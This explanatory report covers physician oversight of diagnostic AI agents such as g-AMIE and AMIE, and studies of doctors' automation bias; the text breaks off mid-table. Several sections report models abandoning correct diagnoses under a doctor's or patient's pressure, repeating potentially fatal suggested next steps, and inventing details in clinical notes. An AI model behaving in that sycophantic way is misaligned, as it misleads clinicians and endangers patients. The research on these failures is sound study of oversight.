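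## How can a doctor supervise an agent that interviews patients?

A doctor can check an agent's advice before the patient sees it, much as a laboratory can check a robot's instructions before the robot acts. In asynchronous oversight, the agent interviews the patient without the doctor present. The doctor later reads the interview, corrects the proposed advice and decides whether to send it. A licensed professional is still responsible for diagnosis and treatment, as health regulations generally require.

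Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of Google's interviewing agent AMIE called g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE). g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model than those used in the Boston clinic trial.

### From the interview to the advice

A consultation with g-AMIE has six steps:

1. The interviewing agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It keeps a running summary of the answers and uses it to choose the next question.
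2. Once it has a provisional differential diagnosis, it asks questions that could help to tell the likeliest conditions apart.
3. It gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
4. Another agent writes a structured note for the doctor and a draft message that tells the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
5. The doctor reviews the note and the message and can edit both.
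6. The doctor either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

During the interview, a guardrail agent checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. Individual medical advice means a diagnosis for that patient or a recommended treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change. If the guardrail agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. The interviewing agent is also told not to give advice, but Vedadi and colleagues considered this insufficient because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

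The note follows SOAP, a format doctors already use. Its four parts are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). The agent writes them in that order, so it records the facts before drawing conclusions from them.

Ten outpatient doctors helped design the screen the supervising doctor uses. It shows the transcript beside the note, so the doctor can check whether the patient said what the note reports.

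### Sixty simulated patients

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scripted cases with actors as the patients. Under UK guidance, physician assistants are expected to be able to diagnose or manage only half of the conditions in these cases independently. The same actor played each case three times by text chat, once each with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, then write a note and a draft message.

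Twenty more experienced doctors acted as supervisors, without knowing who had done each interview. A separate panel of 19 doctors rated the interviews and the notes, both before and after editing. An automated rater compared the diagnoses with the scripted answers.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
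| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The first row is less precise than it looks because only one rater judged each interview. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time about what counted as advice. Raters judged that none of g-AMIE's replies was definitely advice, but some were borderline. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

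The study is good evidence that g-AMIE can do this task, but poor evidence that it is better than clinicians at their usual work. Doctors normally speak to patients, examine them and tell them what they think. In the study they had to type, without training in text consultations, and were not allowed to tell patients their conclusions. Before any supervisor had approved the plan, one doctor broke this rule by telling a patient that they would order blood tests. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' ability in practice.

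The clinicians also wrote their notes without AI help, so the study doesn't show how well it would work for a nurse to interview the patient and an agent to draft the note. The supervisors' blinding may have been imperfect, since g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians'.

### How much time the doctor saves

Supervisors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than primary care doctors spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025). Both studies used actors, but the doctors and cases were different.

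The 40% covers only the review. Supervisors declined to send g-AMIE's message in four of the 60 cases and chose a follow-up consultation instead. Suppose that each follow-up takes as long as a full consultation. If *f* is the share of patients who need one, the doctor's average time, as a fraction of a full consultation, is

$$0.6 + f$$

Four follow-ups in 60 cases reduce the doctor's time saving from 40% to about 33%. If two patients in five needed a follow-up, the doctor would save no time. The saving over an ordinary spoken appointment could also be smaller, because typing a consultation is usually slower than speaking.

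In interviews after the study, supervisors said that reading and editing the notes took significant effort. They still preferred overseeing g-AMIE to overseeing the early-career doctors, and reviewing its longer notes took only slightly more time.

### What the supervisors' edits changed

Supervisors edited often, but their edits seldom improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent raters judged that editing improved the diagnosis in four of its 60 cases, left it about the same in 43 and made it worse in 13. Edits improved more of the clinicians' diagnoses: 12 of the 60 from early-career doctors and 10 of the 60 from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

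The quality of the drafts probably explains part of the difference. The correct condition was in g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in 91.7% of cases, so a supervisor had few chances to add it and many to remove or demote it. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean, in which an unusually good or bad first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The supervisors and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the differential diagnosis. Some edited with the patient in mind, others with the next doctor or billing requirements in mind. None had been trained specifically for the task.

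The doctors' edits to treatment plans tended to improve the follow-up recommendations but worsen the choice of tests, an area where g-AMIE was strong.

Other edits could matter a great deal to a patient without raising the diagnostic score. Supervisors commonly added an escalation to more urgent or intensive care. In one case, g-AMIE's note didn't mention that the next steps might require a hospital stay. Adding this wouldn't change the diagnosis, but it may get the patient to hospital sooner.

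Supervisors also removed misremembered details and, according to the researchers' review of the edits, consistently corrected invented ones. The rate of such errors was 12.5% for g-AMIE, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the two groups of clinicians. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, although such pain is a typical symptom. A supervisor who has the transcript beside the note can catch this kind of mistake.

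The doctors' review may therefore still have been useful. The ratings don't weigh an edit by the harm it prevents, and one timely hospital referral could matter more than several notes that lost a point for completeness. But the review was unreliable. Independent raters approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the supervisor hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% they thought there was too little information to decide.

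Better training and shorter notes might help. A clinic could also show the supervisor which changes affect the diagnosis and ask for a reason before accepting them, though the study didn't test this. Supervisors may also approve wrong advice, and *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that a clinician's review isn't a reliable failsafe.

### Questions the agent never asked

A supervisor can correct a false statement in a note but can't fill in an answer the patient never gave. Each scripted case had ten "red flags", symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about because they could point to or rule out a significant condition. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, so it missed between three and four per case. The two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%.

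Suppose a patient reports a severe headache and the agent never asks how quickly it began. A headache that reaches full strength within a minute can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The agent's note could be well organised and match the transcript, yet give no hint of possible bleeding. The supervisor has to notice the missing question and contact the patient, perhaps hours after the interview.

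With g-AMIE, the supervisor could ask the patient a question only by choosing the follow-up consultation instead of the message. Supervisors said afterwards that they wanted more flexible ways to reach the patient. A short question by text would often be enough and would cost less than a second consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician wouldn't ask about every red flag, because earlier answers make some irrelevant. The lists also had no agreed minimum for a safe consultation, so the 64.2% doesn't mean that a third of the interviews were unsafe. To find out which omissions matter, researchers would need to check whether the missing answers would have changed the diagnosis or the urgency of care.

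Some omissions result from the text format. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* acknowledges that an agent that reads typed messages can't see a rash, hear that someone is short of breath, or guide a patient through a physical examination. The actors in the g-AMIE study could report some examination findings themselves, but a real patient at home often couldn't. Google has since built a version of AMIE for video consultations, but Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes tests only in simulated settings.

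### Live supervision of real patients

In Brodeur and colleagues' Boston trial, real patients used AMIE under much closer supervision, with a doctor watching every chat. But AMIE had more freedom there than g-AMIE, because it told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, before any doctor had approved them. It presented these tentatively, as topics to discuss at the appointment.

Seven doctors shared the supervision after training on when to interrupt. They kept their cameras and microphones off during the chat. The team began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check the transcripts and the supervision before continuing.

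No supervisor had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Supervisors made three remarks, two of which show the advantage of supervising in real time. One supervisor clarified a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. With asynchronous oversight, both patients would have left the chat before a doctor could raise these points.

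*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, twice the number in the March preprint, and noted one made-up statement. That is at most about one chat in 16, but it is a better guide to how often AMIE needed help than the fact that no supervisor stopped a chat, because a supervisor could fix a small problem without ending the conversation.

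A hundred chats without a stop also can't rule out a modest risk. If *p* is the true chance that a chat needs stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The result is therefore compatible with up to about 3% of chats needing to be stopped. At that rate, about 43 of the practice's 1,452 urgent-care visits during the trial would have involved such a chat.

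The true rate could be higher among the people the trial excluded, who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care. Two excluded complaints, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, still came to light only during the chat because the reason for the visit in the patient's chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. An agent working without a live supervisor would have to recognise such cases itself. No patient in the trial went on to emergency care, so the trial couldn't test whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

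AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients, and its first suggestion was correct for 55 (56%). This is well below g-AMIE's 81.7%, but real cases, unlike scripted ones, have no predetermined correct diagnosis, and no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients. Independent raters found AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

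### Choosing when the doctor looks

Live supervision is the safest of these arrangements, but it takes the most of doctors' time, more than an ordinary visit. A doctor has to be present for the whole chat and the discussion afterwards, and the patient then sees another clinician at the appointment. Many patients in Boston also needed help logging in and sharing their screens. Live supervision still makes sense for an early safety trial.

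Vedadi and colleagues also describe a compromise at Alan, a telehealth company. A doctor must rate every reply from its chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

| Arrangement | When the doctor reviews | What the doctor can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | During the chat | Stop it, or add a question or correction before the patient leaves | Occupies a doctor throughout |
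| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Edit replies or take over | Needs a doctor on call, and the patient may act on a reply first |
| g-AMIE | After the interview, before any advice | Edit the note and message, approve them or follow up | A missing question may stay missing |

A clinic could combine these arrangements by using asynchronous oversight for most patients and calling a doctor into the chat when the agent detects a possible emergency. The safety of this approach would depend on the agent asking the questions that reveal the emergency. Software could check the interview against a list of red flags before the patient leaves, much as a laboratory can check a robot's protocol against written rules.

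Neither AMIE study shows whether supervised interviews lead to better care than ordinary appointments, because the Boston trial had no comparison group and the g-AMIE study had no real patients. In February 2026, Google announced a study with the telemedicine company Included Health that could help answer this, as AHA's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) reports. The study randomly assigns patients across the United States and compares AI in virtual care with standard practice, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. It was still under way in August.

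## Do diagnostic models accept right corrections and resist wrong ones?

The doctors who supervised g-AMIE edited its notes directly, so every change took effect, right or wrong. A doctor who discusses a case with a model has less control, because the model may not adopt the doctor's view. Ideally, the model would change its diagnosis when the doctor is right and keep it when the doctor is wrong, but many models released in 2024 and 2025 did only one of these well.

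The most detailed evidence comes from Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with experts' discussions between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models in 21 settings, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. For each case, every setting produced a differential diagnosis and a list of next steps 20 times under each of three conditions:

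- **Alone:** the model read only the case.
- **After expert input:** it also read the experts' differential diagnosis, which included the right answer, and their next steps.
- **After misleading input:** it read the same differential with the right answer removed, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

In one case, the patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb enough vitamin B12. The expert input listed this diagnosis among several possibilities and recommended measuring vitamin B12. The misleading input left the diagnosis out and suggested high-dose corticosteroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

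### Influence the doctor can't see

Content steering occurs when a model absorbs a clinician's suggestions into output that it presents as its own analysis. A doctor who suggests leukaemia and then sees it in the model's "independent" analysis may take it as confirmation from a second source. When the model openly agrees with the suggestion instead, the doctor knows where the idea came from.

Some overlap is expected because a doctor and a model can reach the same conclusion separately, so Lopez and colleagues measured how much the overlap grew after the model saw the doctor's list. For example, if a model names three of a doctor's six diagnoses on its own and five after reading the list, the overlap grows from 50% to 83%, or by 33 percentage points.

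The models were instructed to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the share of answers that contained at least three of the experts' diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

### How much of the improvement is copying?

On average, models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after expert input and 5.4 points less often after misleading input. The gain was statistically significant in all 21 settings and the loss in 14. The table shows, for five of the settings, how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list.

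| Model | Alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Part of the gain came from the models repeating the experts' list, which contained the answer. A program that copied the list word for word would score 100% without any medical reasoning. Without expert input, GPT-4o was much less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was slightly more accurate with that input, which suggests that it was more willing to copy.

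Models also ranked the right diagnosis first more often after expert input. Copying explains this result less well, because the model had to pick one condition from several. Still, choosing from a short list is easier than thinking of the answer. To test whether models are reasoning or just repeating the experts, researchers could give them the experts' interpretation of the findings without any diagnoses.

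*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the models received the combined diagnosis lists of several resident physicians, they included the right diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. A single doctor's list sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes reduced it.

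Combining lists may help because one doctor thinks of a condition that another missed. But a combined list is also more likely to contain the answer, so this study has the same problem with copying.

The misleading input in Lopez and colleagues' experiment left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it, and this was enough to mislead some models. The researchers saw the same effect with lists that doctors had written in an earlier trial of whether the doctor or the AI should assess a case first. The lists that lacked the right diagnosis covered five cases. In three of them, GPT-4o still included the right diagnosis every time. Its rate fell from 100% to 77.5% in the fourth case and from 90% to 2.2% in the fifth. The average loss can therefore be small even when a model fails almost completely on a particular patient.

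The average may also be too low because some models could have seen the published cases in training. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training cutoff. But their supplementary table marks all four settings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as significantly better on the older cases after misleading input.

Without extended reasoning, Claude's rate on the older cases was 74.8% alone and 75.8% after misleading input. On the newer cases, it fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. Claude may have memorized the older cases, or the newer ones may have been harder. A doctor's new patients won't be in the training data, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

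### Corrigibility and resilience

To test open disagreement, the researchers then asked each model for a single final diagnosis. A simulated doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. In the pernicious anaemia case, the doctor gave five reasons for diagnosing cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies lead to red blood cells being destroyed.

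Two measures describe the model's response:

$$\text{corrigibility} = \frac{\text{wrong diagnoses changed to the right one}}{\text{all initially wrong diagnoses}}$$

$$\text{resilience} = \frac{\text{right diagnoses kept}}{\text{all initially right diagnoses}}$$

Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong diagnoses and 100 right ones. After the doctor's challenges, it corrects 80 of the wrong ones and keeps 70 of the right ones. Its corrigibility is 80%, its resilience is 70%, and it now has 150 right diagnoses out of 200.

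A model that always gave in when challenged would correct all 100 wrong diagnoses but lose all 100 right ones, so it would end with 100 right, the same as a model that never changed its answer. To do better, a model has to give in more often when its diagnosis is wrong than when it is right. The last column applies the measured rates to the same 200 diagnoses.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Right after the challenge, out of 200 |
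|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 103 |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct version | 93.5% | 25.4% | 119 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 141 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 120 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 93.4% | 105 |

GPT-4o accepted every right correction, but it also abandoned 97% of its right diagnoses when doctors wrongly challenged them. Across GPT-5's reasoning settings, doctors misled the model only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time, but corrected it only 26.3% to 27.5% of the time.

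Which kind of model is more useful depends on how often the doctor is right. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. If the doctor is right on 80 patients, GPT-4o's final answer would be correct for about 81 and GPT-5's, with high reasoning, for about 40. If the doctor is right on only 20, the figures would be about 22 and 80.

GPT-4o's results nearly match the doctor's own in both situations, so consulting it helps the doctor very little. The firmer model could prevent many of the doctor's mistakes, but only if the doctor takes its objections seriously.

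These figures may overstate the models' corrigibility in ordinary use. The researchers challenged a model only when the right diagnosis was already in its differential, and every model had been shown the experts' list. A doctor might find it harder to get a model to accept a diagnosis it had neither listed nor been shown.

### Seniority and stated reasons

Most models were more likely to accept a plausible wrong diagnosis than an implausible one, which suggests they weighed the argument to some extent. But GPT-4o replaced 78.5% of its right answers with diagnoses that an experienced doctor would not normally consider.

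When a doctor suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, giving reasons made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to switch to it, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to. GPT-5 switched 45.7% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 16.5% when the doctor only named the diagnosis. Claude switched 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare statement as authoritative, though they didn't test this explanation.

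*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied how models respond to false medical claims. Invented evidence made models more likely to accept a claim in the user's first message, but less likely to accept it in a later challenge.

The same study also found that, in multi-turn conversations, the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. If a model gave in to laypeople 20% of the time, it would give in to users claiming to be physicians about 40% of the time.

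In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rank more directly, using 800 medical questions that leading models could already answer. After three rounds of pressure from a simulated chief of medicine, GPT-4o abandoned 96.2% of its right answers, compared with 16.2% when the user only repeatedly asked it to check its answer. The chief supplied no new clinical evidence, so most of these changes came from social pressure.

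Doctors are therefore among the people most able to correct or mislead a model. A hospital may increase both effects by telling the model that its users are physicians.

### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading input also contained 246 next steps that doctors had judged potentially harmful. The table shows the average share of these steps that the models endorsed or included in their own plans.

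| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models tended to repeat the most dangerous suggestions less often, but they differed widely. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

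The first column overstates what a doctor would see, because a doctor normally reads one answer instead of 20. It also includes harmful steps a model would have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overall overlap with harmful steps was at most about half a percentage point higher than when it worked alone.

Some of the repetition was also disclosed. The models had instructions to finish with a combined plan that labelled each item as coming from the AI, the clinician or both. The automated judge looked for next steps in the whole response, so it could count a harmful step that the model had openly credited to the clinician. Such a step is still dangerous, but the clinician is more likely to know where it came from.

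### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for the doctor to admit doubt. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asking the model not to let the doctor's reasoning affect its conclusions. They also tried telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, both on its own and together with the statement of doubt.

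With these prompts, the models recovered the right diagnoses they had lost to misleading input, and they kept the benefit of expert input. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that they repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts were less effective at stopping the models from repeating potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 had repeated 40.7% of these at least once, and with the new prompts it repeated from 37.0% to 51.9%. The prompts also did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the right diagnosis first.

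The paper's sample prompt for misleading input with stated uncertainty mistakenly contains the expert list, which includes pernicious anaemia. The error is probably only in the printed example, because Claude included the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time in this condition, compared with about 90% after expert input.

A doctor who is confidently wrong won't express doubt. A hospital could automatically add the statement of doubt to every message, but then a model might also discount a doctor who was right. Lopez and colleagues didn't measure how these prompts affected corrigibility, so we don't know whether this happens.

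Without reasoning, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often when given misleading input. At higher reasoning settings, the drop was only 1.7 to 4.4 points. Claude and Gemini showed no such consistent pattern. More reasoning also takes more time and money, and GPT-5 was much harder to correct when it used reasoning.

It isn't clear that reasoning itself made GPT-5 so firm. The version without reasoning was a separate chat model, and corrigibility hardly varied among the reasoning settings. Other differences in how OpenAI trained the two models could explain much of the gap.

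A hospital can run a model 20 times on the same case and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. With this filter, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the model repeats falls from 32.1% to 5.3%.

That comparison overstates the filter's practical benefit because its baseline includes every step that appeared in any of the 20 runs. A doctor reading one answer would have a 10% chance of seeing a harmful step that appears in two of the 20 runs, and the filter would reduce this to zero. But a harmful step that appears in 12 runs would pass the filter, raising the doctor's chance of seeing it from 60% to 100%.

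The filter also removes useful advice. On average, it kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful next steps and discarded 20.5%, while the models never repeated the remaining 6.4%. For the Gemini models, it kept only 51.4% to 55.1%. For GPT-4o, it kept 95.8%, but also 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. Filtering by repetition works poorly for a model that consistently copies what the doctor writes.

Xiao and colleagues trained small models on examples of holding firm when a user gave no new evidence. They compared their method, R-FT, with two earlier methods that teach models when to resist persuasion and when to accept it. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the same trade-off between firmness and openness to correction.

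| Training method | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| R-FT | 99.8% | 59.7% |

Without any of this training, the model kept only 1.6% of its right answers under pressure. R-FT almost eliminated that weakness, but the trained model rejected about two in five corrections backed by valid clinical evidence. A hospital that tested only for resistance to pressure would choose R-FT without discovering that it also makes the model reject valid corrections.

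### Newer models and simulated patients

The closest test of models released later in 2026 used simulated patients instead of doctors. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases. The simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms or test results.

When the patient's belief was a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. All nine models, several of them older or much smaller, averaged 32.1%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude never adopted the belief and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 2.8% of the time.

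However, the two newer models often abandoned their first diagnosis without adopting the one the patient suggested. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, Claude changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. On questions based on US medical licensing exams, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points.

When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65.0% of conversations. Lopez and colleagues' judge recorded only whether a model had kept its diagnosis or switched to the doctor's, so their study could not separately count switches to a third diagnosis.

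These results are only a partial replication. The researchers turned off reasoning, which may have made the models easier to sway. The challenges also came from patients, and a doctor's challenge might have affected the same models more. The newer models seem better at rejecting a particular false claim, but their accuracy can still fall when someone objects.

### What simulated arguments leave out

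A medical student wrote the supporting reasons for Lopez and colleagues' arguments and a clinician reviewed them, so each argument was short, polished and consistent with the case. No doctor took part in the arguments themselves. Real doctors may write less clearly, change their minds or mention several possibilities at once, which might make a good correction harder for a model to recognise.

The cases were also unusual. The researchers had excluded cases that nobody could solve from the initial presentation, and the rest were still difficult enough for a leading journal to publish. Models may be firmer about common illnesses, or they may give in just as readily because the pressure comes from the doctor's authority. The study can't show which.

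The simulated doctors also argued from facts that the model already had. In a clinic, a doctor often challenges a diagnosis because of new evidence, such as a lump found during an examination or a new test result. Keeping the original diagnosis would then be a mistake, though the same firmness would earn a high resilience score in these experiments. A more realistic test would record real disagreements between doctors and models, including any new findings, and compare both opinions with the diagnosis that later tests confirmed.

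## Do doctors notice when the model is wrong?

A model that rejects a doctor's mistaken correction helps the patient only if the doctor can tell that the model is right. Doctors also need to recognize when the model is wrong, and its bad advice can read as smoothly as its good advice. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well doctors judge a model's advice by planting errors in it, adding warnings, or changing when doctors see it.

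### Three flawed recommendations in six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For each case, they could open a recommendation from GPT-4o, use conventional resources, or ignore the model. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4o's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

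NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the patients were fictitious and that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by trained doctors.

| Measure | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
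|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two measures overlap because the reasoning score depends heavily on whether the physician chose the right diagnosis. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, the best leading diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, relevant finding or good next step earned at most one.

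The averages also understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, they differed by about 28 points on the three altered ones.

Automation bias may not explain all of this loss. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice still lacked the correct answer that the other group was shown. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the loss came from accepting errors and how much from lacking correct advice. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the 20-hour course made anyone more careful.

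Results from other studies differ on how well doctors resist bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more.

Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped in both studies, but the studies are too different to give a single rate at which doctors miss errors.

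People may also be poor judges of whether a model has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. So a hospital can't find the harmful cases by asking doctors how much the model influenced them.

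### A traffic light for the model's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Two groups had access to the same kind of flawed advice, but only one saw the display. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

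The top of the display showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to discourage physicians from expecting perfection. Below it, each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a coloured light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Under the registered rules given in Syfrah (2026), the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

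Suppose that ChatGPT's general accuracy is 90%. These invented ratings show how the rules work.

| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 60%, 50% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 75% | 92% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, the average hides one model's low confidence. A doctor would probably learn more from seeing which model disagreed and what diagnosis it gave instead. The trial didn't compare the light with such a display, or test the two parts of the display separately.

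In the third row, all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, so the light turns green and the doctor has more reason to trust the wrong advice than with no light. Suppose each model misses 20% of ChatGPT's errors. If the misses are independent, all three models will miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if 10% of the errors come from a misconception that all the models share, at least 10% of the errors will get a green light.

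Models trained on similar texts may well share misconceptions, and the trial wasn't a hard test of this problem. The researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations, so the three checking models had no particular reason to make the same ones. The models might be less likely to catch a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own, especially in a case that is difficult for every model, so the display may work less well in practice than in the trial.

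The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and flawed advice, so it could hide some of the harm done if red and orange lights lead doctors to reject good recommendations. A hospital considering such a display would need to know how often it shows red for sound advice and green for flawed advice, measured on errors the model made on its own.

### Should the doctor or the model go first?

A hospital can also change whether the doctor or the model analyses a case first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using a customised version of GPT-4. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using conventional resources, then pasted their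 answers into the system and could revise them after reading its response.

The system could also synthesize the two views in a table of possible diagnoses, with a short critique. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the clinician, the model or both. It appeared automatically when the clinician went first and was optional when the model went first.

| Method | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) |
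|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
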